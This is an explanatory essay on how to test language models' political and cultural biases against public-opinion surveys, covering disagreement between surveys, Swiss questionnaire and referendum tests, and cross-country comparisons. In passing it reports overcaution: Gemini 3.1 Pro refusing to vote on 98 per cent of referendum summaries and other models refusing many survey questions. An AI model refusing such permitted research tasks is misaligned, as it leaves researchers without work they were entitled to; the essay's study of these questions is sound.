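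Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do much worse on rare groups such as Black Republicans. Their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The average error was 26.9 points for the 121 Black Republicans and 29.5 for Republicans as a whole. The model picked the wrong majority side on half the questions for Black Republicans, compared with a fifth for Republicans as a whole, but with only 121 respondents, sampling error can easily flip the survey's majority on a close question.

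Another of their experiments is evidence against simple recall. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 different orders. Support for a policy varied by at least 6 points between orders, and by 20 points on one abortion question. If the model had been repeating a memorized national percentage, the order of a person's age, race and party should not have mattered.

### Predicting results that nobody had published

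Models can predict some results they could not have seen. The January 2026 questions were new, and the average error was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 on politics to 23.4 on health care. But Morris and Leff report an error of only 3.8 points on interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park, an answer no earlier poll could have supplied. The descriptions of respondents included their 2024 vote, which was probably enough to predict their interest.

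Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched about 90 per cent of real respondents' presidential votes in surveys from 2012 to 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 results, but the model could infer most votes from the party and ideology in the respondents' descriptions.

Elections are a cleaner test because the outcome becomes public on a known date. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts that the company froze five weeks before the vote in 14 races. GPT-6 Sol answered as 1,000 simulated people in each state. The simulations' typical error in the margin between the parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. The simulations had the correct winner in nine races, compared with ten for the polling averages.

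Both methods were too favourable to Republicans, by an average of 5.7 points for the simulations and 3.8 for the polls. Without those average errors, the typical misses would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points, a small difference across 14 races. An outdated picture of the electorate could explain part of the simulations' Republican lean, although the polls leaned the same way. The simulations also benefited from real data, because Verasight had matched the simulated electorate to the 2024 results and to Pew's 2026 figures on party affiliation.

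Newer questions also may not always be harder. In Bang and colleagues' results, the best score was about twice as high on the polls from late 2026 as on the older surveys. But the questions were different, so we can't tell from this comparison how much having seen a survey's results affects a model's score.

The most favourable evidence comes from a 2024 study in which Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, most of which measured how a message or a change of wording affected people's answers. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85 overall and at 0.90 for studies that were unpublished at the model's training cut-off, which is strong evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation. But a model can predict effects well and still get the level of opinion wrong. If one message raises support from 30 to 35 per cent and another raises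 it from 30 to 40, and a model predicts rises from 50 to 60 and from 50 to 70, its predicted effects are exactly proportional to the real ones, but its starting point is 20 points too high.

A study led by the London School of Economics compared simulated respondents with 7,755 people from seven sampling services. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* reports that the AI results can fall within the range of the human ones. Electric Twin, a company that sells synthetic data, supported the work. The seven services included opt-in panels and recruitment through Facebook and Instagram. The more such samples disagree, the easier it is for a simulation to fall within their range. Verasight and Pew each used a single panel as the standard, so the same simulated answers could fail their tests and pass this one.

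## Repeating the test on a second survey of the same country

A study that uses one panel as its standard can't show how its result would change with another panel, however many people the pollster interviews. If the sample grows from 5,000 people to 50,000, the margin of error falls by about two-thirds, but everyone still answers the same questions in the same order and mode (online, on paper or by telephone), and the pollster applies the same weights. If the wording shifts answers 5 points to the right, it does so in every sample and resample, so the error bars don't include that shift.

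The larger of two surveys can be the less accurate one, as with the American estimates of vaccine uptake. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India in 2021, a survey with about 25,000 responses overestimated uptake by 37 percentage points on average, while one with about 2,700 overestimated it by 14.

### How far surveys of one country disagree

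Several American pollsters regularly ask about religion, which makes it a good subject for comparing them. There is no official figure to settle their disagreements because the law bars the census from asking about religion, as Religion Unplugged's *Why We Don't Really Know What America Believes* explains.

Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* compares Pew's results with those of Gallup and the General Social Survey. Soler does the same for the Cooperative Election Study in *Does the CES accurately reflect America's religious landscape?* The table gives percentages of US adults.

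| | Pew, 2023–24 | Gallup, 2023 | General Social Survey, 2022 | Cooperative Election Study, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 62 | 68 | 64 | – |
| No religion | 28–29 | 22 | 27 | – |
| Religion is very important | 38 | 45 | – | 37.5 |
| Attends services at least monthly | 33 | 41 | 32 | 33 |

If a model estimated that 37 per cent of Americans attend services every month, the estimate would be 4 points too high by Pew's figure and 4 points too low by Gallup's. A researcher with only Pew's survey would report a religious bias, while one with only Gallup's would report a secular bias.

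Survey mode probably explains part of the difference, since Gallup does most of its interviews by telephone, and people report more churchgoing to an interviewer than on a form. Wording matters too. Burge (2020) points out that the General Social Survey asks for a person's "religious preference" and offers four religious answers before "no religion", while the Cooperative Election Study asks for a "present religion, if any" and lists atheist, agnostic and "nothing in particular" among eleven choices. According to *How Many "Nones" Are There?*, the two surveys' estimates of people without a religion differed by more than 8 points in 2018, and the General Social Survey had far more Protestants who never go to church. Some people who count as Protestants in the General Social Survey would apparently count as "nothing in particular" in the Cooperative Election Study.

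Even two surveys by the same pollster can disagree. In Pew Research Center's large religion survey, 38 per cent of adults said religion was very important to them, compared with 42 per cent in its yearly reference survey. In both surveys, most people answered online or on paper. Pew suspects that the religion survey's many earlier questions about belief affected the answers.

Two surveys can get different results even when their questions are worded identically. In 1980, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Study asked some of the same questions within a few months of each other. In *House Effects*, Tom W. Smith (1981) found significant differences on 16 of the 17 items, mainly because the election study's interviewers encouraged people to admit that they had no opinion, and more of them did. Without the "don't know" answers, the average total variation distance between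 the surveys was still 9.1 points on six items with seven-point scales and 4.3 points on eleven items about public spending. If each survey had 1,500 respondents and their answers were evenly spread, sampling error alone would produce distances of about 3.6 and 2.1 points. Smith attributes some of the rest to real changes in opinion between the surveys, particularly on defence.

The source of the respondents can matter as much as the questionnaire. In the London School of Economics study of simulated respondents, people from seven British sampling services answered the same questionnaire. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* that voting intention differed by up to 20 points between services. Weighting by age, gender, education and past vote cut the differences across the questionnaire by more than 80 per cent. The study's two authors hold shares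 in Electric Twin, which paid for the study and benefits if human samples disagree. The effect of weighting is still plausible, because the services had recruited very different people.

### Separating the model from the survey

In the 1960s and 1970s, the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalisability theory for a similar problem in educational testing. A pupil's mark for an essay depends on the pupil, the topic and the examiner. If one examiner marks 50 essays by each pupil, each pupil's average is very precise, but nobody knows whether another examiner would rank the pupils in the same order. The theory divides the variation in marks among these sources and calculates how much each contributes to the uncertainty of the final result.

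In a bias test, the model takes the pupil's place, and the questions, prompts and surveys vary around it. A survey that makes every model look 3 points worse doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking changes if a survey makes one model look worse than the others, which statisticians call an interaction between model and survey. For a study with $n_s$ surveys, $n_q$ questions from each and $n_p$ prompts, the variance of the error in a model's average gap, relative to other models, is roughly

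$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mq}}{n_s\,n_q}$$

Here $\sigma_{ms}$ is the typical amount by which a model's relative gap shifts from one survey to another. The other two terms are the corresponding amounts for prompts and for questions, and sampling error can be included in the question term.

Suppose the typical shift is 2 points between surveys and 10 points between questions, ignoring prompts. The last column of the table shows the standard error a researcher would calculate from the variation between questions alone.

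| Design | True standard error | Standard error from questions alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 survey, 100 questions | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 survey, 1,000 questions | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 surveys, 25 questions each | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 surveys, 100 questions each | 1.1 | 0.5 |

A hundred questions spread over four surveys give a more reliable comparison than a thousand from one. With one survey, the researcher also cannot estimate the 2-point shift, so adding questions shrinks the reported uncertainty to 0.3 while the real uncertainty stays at 2.0.

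Published estimates of the other terms vary with the task. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites an analysis in which the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variation in political test results and the phrasing explained under 2 per cent. In the free-text passages that Amayuelas and colleagues collected, by contrast, differences between requests explained 88 per cent of the variation. The setup also matters. Cummins (2025) found in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* that the quality of a configuration varied from one measure to another.

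### An example with three surveys

Suppose a researcher compares two models with three surveys of the same country and gets these average gaps, in percentage points:

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10.33 |
| Model B | 11 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.50 |
| B minus A | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

A researcher who had only Survey 1 would rank A ahead by 2 points. If that survey were large, the lead could easily be statistically significant. With Survey 2 alone, B would lead by the same amount.

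Across all three surveys, A's average gap is smaller by 0.17 points. The differences have a standard deviation of 2.02, and dividing this by the square root of three gives a standard error of about 1.2. With only three surveys, a 95 per cent interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual two. The interval runs from about −4.9 to 5.2, which includes zero, so the data don't support a ranking.

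As with a sample of questions, that interval applies to the wider claim that A would be closer to the public on surveys like these. A's average is slightly lower on these three surveys, subject to sampling noise, but few readers are interested in these three alone.

If the differences kept the same spread, the researcher would need about 18 surveys to narrow the interval to 1 point either way. Few countries have that many good surveys on comparable subjects. Researchers will therefore usually be unable to resolve small differences between models, and one survey is not enough to justify a leaderboard that ranks models by tenths of a point.

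### Repeating the same survey

Running the same survey again is a cheaper check, but it tests something different. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a questionnaire about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples through Prolific and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study has 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

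The researchers scored how consistently each kind of sample reproduced its own results from wave to wave. The human samples had an average pass rate of 0.87. Synthetic respondents generated in a batch from a single prompt reached 0.59, and generating them one after another raised this to 0.75. A two-stage method, based on generating a varied set of personas and then expanding it, reached 0.86. However, the synthetic samples' average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions.

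The 0.86 shows that the simulation's errors are repeatable, which makes them easier to study but no smaller. A researcher who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the simulation worked. Similarly, a bias test that produces the same gap every month is repeatable but not necessarily accurate.

All three human samples came from Prolific in successive weeks, so the figure of 0.87 also measures only how well a result repeats within that pool of people. In the London School of Economics study, Prolific's participants were younger and more educated than those of other services. A different panel would probably have agreed less well, particularly on product perceptions and multi-item scales, which were less stable than broad preferences even across the three Prolific samples.

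### Swiss questionnaires and Swiss referendums

Changing the kind of instrument is a harder test than changing the pollster. Switzerland is convenient for this test because it has two different instruments. Before elections, voters can use Smartvote, an online questionnaire that compares their answers with the candidates' answers, and several times a year they vote on specific proposals in national referendums. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave language models both the Smartvote questions and the referendum proposals.

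For the questionnaire, 66 models answered 75 policy questions in German, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Each question came with arguments for and against, and the four possible answers ran from "yes" to "no". Barmettler left out eight questions about budgets, which had a different format, and compared the rest with the answers of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. The members belonged to six parties, from the Social Democrats and Greens on the left to the Swiss People's Party on the right.

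Nine leading models also voted on 48 proposals that went to referendums between March 2021 and March 2026. They read the government's official booklets in German, French, Italian or Romansh, at three levels of detail, and had to answer yes or no. The main analysis used the short German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98 per cent of these, leaving eight models. Barmettler compared the eight models' votes with the parties' official recommendations.

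For each model, Barmettler calculated the correlation between how far right a party stands and how much the model agrees with it. A strongly negative correlation means that agreement falls steadily from left to right.

| Eight models | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 | 0 |
| Agreement with the Social Democrats, compared with the Centre party | 4 points higher | 22 points lower |

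The correlation moved in the same direction for all eight models. On the referendums, five agreed most with the Centre party, while Claude agreed most with the Green Liberals on both tests. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points and agreement with the centre-right FDP by only 6. Part of the overall fall comes from having two possible answers instead of four, but Barmettler argues that this cannot reverse the pattern.

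Barmettler also tested whether models further to the left on the questionnaire voted further to the left in the referendums. The correlation was −0.25 (*p* = 0.55). Barmettler concludes that a model's positions on the two tests are decoupled, but eight models are too few to show that. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to +0.55, so a moderate positive relationship is still possible. The models' answers to the questionnaire were also very similar, and a correlation tends to be weak in a group that varies so little, even when two tests measure the same thing. The shift in the average pattern is much better evidence than this correlation.

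### Unstable bias or two different things

The models' referendum votes mostly stayed the same when the format of the booklet changed. Models gave the same vote at all three levels of detail on 81 to 96 per cent of the proposals, and GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 98 per cent. This counts against explaining the Swiss results entirely by saying that models have no stable politics and their answers follow the format.

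The charge of instability is fairer for Mistral and Llama. Mistral voted the same way in all four languages on only half of the proposals. It approved 17 per cent of all proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, although it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions.

For the more consistent models, it is more likely that the two tests measure different things. Barmettler favours the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they face a specific bill. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will move away from the left without becoming more conservative in any other sense. Grok fits this description well, approving only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejecting 91 per cent of the progressive ones and 94 per cent of the conservative ones. Mistral was similar in German. But the other six models approved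 between 45 and 65 per cent of the proposals, so caution explains less of their shift.

The contrast between principles and concrete trade-offs is also less sharp than the study's title suggests. A minimum wage of 4,000 francs is a fairly concrete proposal, and the Smartvote prompts included arguments on both sides, while the short referendum summaries did not.

Memory of the results may account for some of the shift. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 98 per cent of the referendums. Barmettler argues that remembering the outcomes would not determine which party a model agreed with. But if the centre parties were on the winning side more often than the others, a model that repeated the results would look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in the models' rates on votes held after their release, but no model had more than eight such votes, and Llama's rate fell from 75 to 62.5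 per cent.

The topics differ as well. A cleaner experiment would put the same 48 proposals to the models as Smartvote-style questions. The format would explain the difference in results if the models then agreed with the left, and the choice of topics would explain it if they still agreed with the centre.

Whichever explanation is right, the questionnaire result is evidence of how models answer questionnaires, and it doesn't justify predicting how a model would advise a Swiss voter on a particular referendum. All 66 models agreed more with the left than with the right on Smartvote, and Barmettler cites earlier work by Rozado that found a leftward lean in 24 models on 15 political tests. A lean that recurs so widely is not an accident of one set of questions, though it may not extend to other tasks.

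### One method on two surveys

Barmettler changed the instrument, the topics and the human standard together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) changed less in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, using the same prompts, models and measures on ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey. The prompts described individual respondents by traits such as age, sex and education, and four models answered as those respondents.

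The researchers compared the models with a lookup table that predicted each person's answer using only how people with the same traits usually answer. The table correctly predicted 58.9 per cent of individual answers on the American survey and 38.8 per cent on the international one. The researchers also measured how much more of the variation in answers a trait explains among simulated people than among real ones. This excess is positive when the model exaggerates how much a person's group determines their opinions. The figures below are for prompts that asked for a single answer.

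| Model | Accuracy compared with the lookup table, US survey | Same, international survey | Median excess, US survey | Same, international survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.3 points | −21.8 points | 0.048 | 0.087 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.1 | −13.9 | 0.051 | 0.136 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −2.6 | −15.2 | 0.081 | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9.3 | −20.9 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

The two main failures appeared on both surveys. No model did better than the lookup table, and every model exaggerated the effect of group membership. In one case, political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in a model's answers.

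The ranking of the models carried over less well. Haiku was 9 points more accurate than the small Llama model on the American survey and about 1 point less accurate on the international one. This is a real case of the interaction between model and survey that the three-survey example imitates. A company that chose a model by its accuracy on the General Social Survey could have picked the worst of the four for questions about values in other countries.

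Prompt effects varied between the surveys too. Reversing the order of the options changed about 10 per cent of Sonnet's answers and 11 per cent of Haiku's on the American survey. On the international survey, the figures were 14 and 23 per cent.

The World Values Survey differs from the General Social Survey in the countries covered, the subjects and the length of the answer scales, so this comparison can't explain why the models did so much worse on the World Values Survey. Long scales are probably part of the reason, since an exact match is harder with ten options than with two. But Chen and colleagues found that the models also trailed the lookup table when near misses earned partial credit. The differences between the surveys make the failures that appeared on both more convincing, because an oddity of American questionnaires could not have caused them on both.

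### What tends to carry over

Surveys that differ in how many people give each answer often show similar correlations. The Cooperative Election Study has 5 percentage points fewer Protestants than Pew's survey and shows a slightly more secular country on most measures. Yet Soler found that the correlation between the importance of religion and conservative ideology was 0.42 in one and 0.45 in the other, and that the correlations for frequency of prayer were 0.37 and 0.40. In the old comparison between the General Social Survey and the election study, Smith also found that the correlations between people's attitudes and their education, sex, race and region barely differed, even though the answers themselves did.

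If one survey shows everyone as 3 points less religious than another does, the gap between liberals and conservatives is the same in both. A finding that a model is closer to Democrats than to Republicans is therefore more likely to hold in a second survey than a finding that it is 12 points from the public. The first finding might still not hold, because a different pollster may ask about subjects on which the parties differ less.

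The models that Suh and colleagues trained on Pew's questions also did better on questions from the General Social Survey, so they had learned more than Pew's way of asking questions.

### What each design allows a researcher to claim

The evidence needed depends on how far the claim reaches.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One survey | The model's answers to these questions differ from this survey's results by a stated amount. | Whether another pollster's wording, topics and respondents would give the same result |
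| Several surveys of one country | The model's answers differ from public opinion in that country, as surveys measure it, by a stated range. | Whether the difference appears outside questionnaires |
| Several kinds of instrument | The model leans the same way in several kinds of task in that country. | Whether it does so in other countries and languages |

A useful second survey comes from a different organisation and, if possible, uses a different mode. The prompt, the method of collecting the model's answers and the distance measure should stay the same, or the researcher won't know what caused a change in the result. Where the two surveys ask nearly the same question, the distance between their human answers can be compared with the model's distance from each survey. Pew and Gallup differ by 8 points on monthly churchgoing, so a model that is 5 points from one of them may be no further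 from the truth than the polls are.

A study should report its results for each survey separately before averaging them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tests a training method on 376 items from the General Social Survey, 53 from the World Values Survey and 44 from the American National Election Study. In a simple average over all the items, the General Social Survey would count for about 80 per cent of the score, so a method that worked on that survey and failed on the other two could still look successful.

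If the two surveys give different results, researchers should not drop the inconvenient one. The difference may show that the original claim was too broad, or that a model's lean is limited to certain subjects. In OpinionQA, for example, a generally liberal model was closest to conservatives on religion.

"Language models are left-wing" is a common claim of this kind. A version that fits the Swiss evidence would be: "When 66 language models answered policy questions from the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire in German, they agreed more with Swiss left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. When eight leading models voted on 48 national referendums, most agreed more with centrist parties." This version is longer, but readers can tell which models were tested, what they did and whose positions they were compared with.

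## Testing the finding in other countries and languages

"Left-leaning" and "unrepresentative" describe a model relative to a particular public. A second survey of the same country can show whether the first measured that public accurately, but not how the model would compare with a public whose opinions are distributed differently.

### One answer, three publics

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. The table compares this model, and an invented one that chooses the economy 45 per cent of the time, with survey results from three countries. Gaps are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the model chooses the economy less often than the public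 does.

| Country | Public choosing "a strong economy" | Gap for Anthropic's model | Gap for the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | −39.9 | +3.8 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | −47.3 | −3.7 |
| Russia | 83.1% | −81.7 | −38.1 |

The invented model's answer looks slightly too focused on the economy when compared with the American public's answers and slightly too focused on democracy when compared with the Turkish public's, and it is extreme when compared with the Russian public's. Anthropic's model puts democracy first more often than the public in all three countries, so only the size of the gap between its answers and the public's depends on the country.

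Political labels are harder to transfer, because "left" depends on where a country's parties stand. Suppose a model supports a welfare policy 60 per cent of the time. In one country, 60 per cent of left-wing voters and 20 per cent of right-wing voters support the policy, so the model matches the left. In another, the figures are 90 and 60 per cent, so the same model matches the right.

### What carries over from American research

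Durmus and colleagues took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, and published them as GlobalOpinionQA. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

This result is compatible with OpinionQA, in which no model came close to the American public. OpinionQA measured how far models were from Americans, while GlobalOpinionQA ranked countries by their closeness to one model. On the question about democracy, the model is 40 points from Americans but still closer to them than to Turks or Russians. The ranking is fairly rough, because pollsters didn't ask every question in every country, so two countries' scores can rest on different questions, and because the formula doesn't apply survey weights to respondents.

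The American finding that holds up best in other countries is that models' answers vary too little. In *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?*, Geng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 respond to nine statements as 16,132 European Social Survey respondents from Germany, Greece, Bulgaria and Italy. When it responded as women, its answers on whether the government should reduce income differences hardly varied. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) tested two small open models on 42 questions from a later round of the survey, covering 30 countries. The spread of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers was about 60 per cent of the human spread.

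Pew found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between American demographic groups, but models make countries look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing or flirting, are in ten situations. The models estimated the differences between societies at 43 to 49 per cent of their measured size, or 47 to 54 per cent after a correction for sampling noise. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 between their estimates and the survey's, though they did better on kissing and flirting.

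Models still represent some people worse than others, but the difference is not simply between the West and everywhere else. Geng and colleagues report that their simulations worked worst for Bulgarians. But on whether gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish, GPT-4o's average answer differed from the German average by 1.37 points on a five-point scale and from the Bulgarian average by 1.11. Adding each person's occupation to the prompt cut those errors to 0.33 for Germany and 0.10 for Bulgaria.

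*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used the International Social Survey Programme, a yearly survey whose records cover 481,629 people in more than 30 countries. Models predicted individual respondents' answers from their demographic details. The best were right about 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 22.1 per cent for random guessing. On religion and social inequality, they were less accurate for Africans than for Europeans, North Americans and people in Oceania. Part of that difference could arise because individual answers are harder to predict where opinion is more divided. The main tests also used only 500 people per subject, spread over 25 to 39 countries, which leaves roughly 13 to 20 people in each, too few to draw conclusions about any single country.

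One of OpinionQA's clearest results, that models represent people over 65 poorly, did not reappear in SocioBench. The models it tested predicted the answers of people over 55 more accurately than those of several younger groups on questions about the role of government and social networks. The two tests aren't equivalent, because OpinionQA's result concerns default answers and SocioBench's concerns steered ones. Still, it would be rash to claim that language models misrepresent older people in general.

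The results on religion also differ outside the United States. In OpinionQA, the most liberal model was closest to conservatives on religion. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, and concluded that the models match public opinion on broad social issues but fail to match it on religion. The table shows the models' scores on OpinionQA's alignment formula, as percentages.

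| Type of question | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| Religion | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| Demographics | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| Other | 92.8 | 89.5 |

These figures only partly support the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini scored lower on demographic questions than on religious ones, and Gemini scored lower on the "other" category. A more accurate conclusion would be that both models did best on politics. The researchers' evidence about religious minorities comes mostly from separate tests of stereotypes. In one, GPT-4o-mini judged negative descriptions of Shia and Sunni Muslims in India to be more plausible than positive ones, and did the reverse for Hindus and Sikhs. That may be a serious fault, but the test doesn't measure a gap between the model's opinions and those of Indian Muslims.

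### A global survey is also a single reference

A survey of 60 countries has one questionnaire, one set of topics and one coordinating organisation, so a badly worded question can affect every country's results. A global survey also has problems that a national panel doesn't.

The human figures are more precise for some countries than for others. The European Social Survey round that Geng and colleagues used had 8,725 respondents in Germany and 875 in Cyprus. Ignoring survey weights, the noise floor on an evenly split question is 0.4 points for Germany and 1.3 points for Cyprus. Wang dealt with this by drawing 685 people from every country, the number available in the smallest sample. This makes precision comparable across countries but reduces it for those with larger samples.

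Translation changes the wording of survey questions. Pew interviewed people in Asia in their own languages, but the public files give the questions only in English. Shankar and colleagues therefore hired translators to translate them back into Hindi, Sinhala, Thai and other languages. The translators agreed well with one another, but the wording a model received still differed from what respondents had heard. Durmus and colleagues had the model itself translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the results.

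People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Suppose two publics favour a policy equally, but people in one country tend to say "strongly agree" while people in the other say "agree". A model that always outputs "agree" will seem to represent the second country better, although both publics hold the same view of the policy.

Models can misread the answer scale. For most questions, Wang's main test gave only a range of numbers, such as "0-10", without labels for the ends. Qwen ranked the 30 countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. Ten of those 11 were among the 13 reversed questions, where a higher number meant less of what was being measured. On freedom for gay and lesbian people, the correlation between the simulated and real country averages was −0.82. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model had mixed up Europe's most and least tolerant countries.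 In a follow-up on 22 questions, Wang labelled both ends of the scale in words. Adding the country's name to the prompt had previously made the rankings worse on the reversed questions, but with the labels it improved them on eight out of ten.

### The dispute over comparability

Survey researchers have a formal version of this worry. A set of questions has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying attitude tend to give the same answers whichever country they live in. In the usual model, person *i* in country *c* answers question *j* with

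$$y_{ij} = \tau_j^{(c)} + \lambda_j^{(c)}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where η is the person's attitude, λ is how strongly the question reflects that attitude, τ is the expected answer of someone whose attitude is zero, and ε is everything else. If λ is the same in every country, researchers can compare how the attitude relates to age or income. To compare country averages, they need τ to be the same too. If a mild translation raises τ by half a point in one country, that country's average rises by half a point without any difference in attitudes.

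José Alemán and Dwayne Woods argued in 2016 that the value indices built from the World Values Survey fail this test across its full range of countries. Christian Welzel and colleagues replied in 2021 that the problem is overstated. They pointed out that when nearly everyone in a country answers at one end of a scale, answers have little room to vary, which shrinks the correlations between questions. A statistical test then shows a lack of invariance even if people everywhere understand the questions in the same way. They also found that the indices still predicted other differences between countries despite the lack of invariance.

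*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a counterargument by Meuleman and colleagues that ignoring the problem distorts conclusions. It also cites Sokolov's finding that only the personal-choices part of Welzel's own index of "emancipative values" is comparable across countries.

How much this dispute matters for a test of bias depends on the claim. Researchers can measure the gap between a model and Nigerians on one question even if Nigerians and Germans use the scale differently. But if they claim that the model represents Germans better than Nigerians, both groups need to use the scale in roughly the same way. Welzel's defence does little to support that second claim, because it concerns whether indices made from several questions can predict other things, while most model studies compare answers to single questions.

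The comparison between people and models may be less reliable than the one between countries. Didenko and colleagues report that Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires, which include both statements and their opposites. People who agreed with the statements tended to disagree with the opposites, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with the statements also agreed more with the opposites. A model's average can therefore match a country's without reflecting the same attitude.

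### How stable the rankings are

Many studies conclude by naming the countries a model most resembles. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether trivial changes in question format alter such results. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often had a larger effect. A study that used only one format could therefore have named a different country if it had used another.

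Khan and colleagues also questioned a report that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. The original experiment forced the model to choose between saving people in one country and people in another. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of the 11 countries. The forced choices did follow a pattern, so the model may still have some lean, but it is hard to call that pattern a deeply held value.

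Their other results are weaker evidence against such evaluations than they seem. Similarity on one or two cultural dimensions poorly predicted similarity on all six, but this was also true of the human data. When a model was prompted to answer as someone from a given country, its answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as countries were from one another, or 1.9 times with an optimised prompt. Some of that distance probably arises because a single answer from a model is compared with a national average, which is seldom near the end of a scale. The researchers say their work doesn't show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

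Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to place 12 models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses ten survey questions to arrange countries along two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including three Chinese Qwen models, were all in the self-expression half, where most Western countries are.

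Their exact positions were much less secure. Changing the tone of the prompt to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between actual countries, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by only 0.1. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad divided the variation across repeated runs and prompts by the variation between models:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

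This noise-to-signal ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs. The "signal" is how much the models differ from one another, so a high ratio means the test can't distinguish them. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be high even though the shared bias was real.

Didenko and colleagues report a more optimistic result. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices that express opposing values. The models' scores shifted by more than 20 per cent of the scale when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. But the options always appeared in the same order, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automated check could identify the option that counted toward the score, that option came second. A model with a fixed preference for the second option would therefore rank high under every condition.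 The scenarios also have no human answers, so the ranking can show that one model is more secular than another but not which country either resembles.

Together, these results support broad statements, such as that most models' answers fall on the self-expression side of the map, but not precise ones, such as that a model's values are closest to Canada's.

### The prompt's language and the country it names

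Researchers who want a model's answers for Turkey can ask in Turkish, name Turkey in an English prompt, or do both. Naming the country tests what the model can say about Turks. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) warns that this mixes up knowledge of a culture with the values a model expresses by itself. Asking in Turkish without naming a country comes closer to what a Turkish user would see, and *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses language as the only cue.

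The two methods can produce opposite answers. Durmus and colleagues asked the model whether the government should be able to prevent statements that call for violent protest. When they asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model's answer was yes, which is also the view of 57 per cent of Turks. When they asked in Turkish without naming the country, its answer favoured free speech. Across the whole dataset, naming a country made the model's answers most similar to that country's, but changing the language did not make them most similar to those of countries where that language is spoken.

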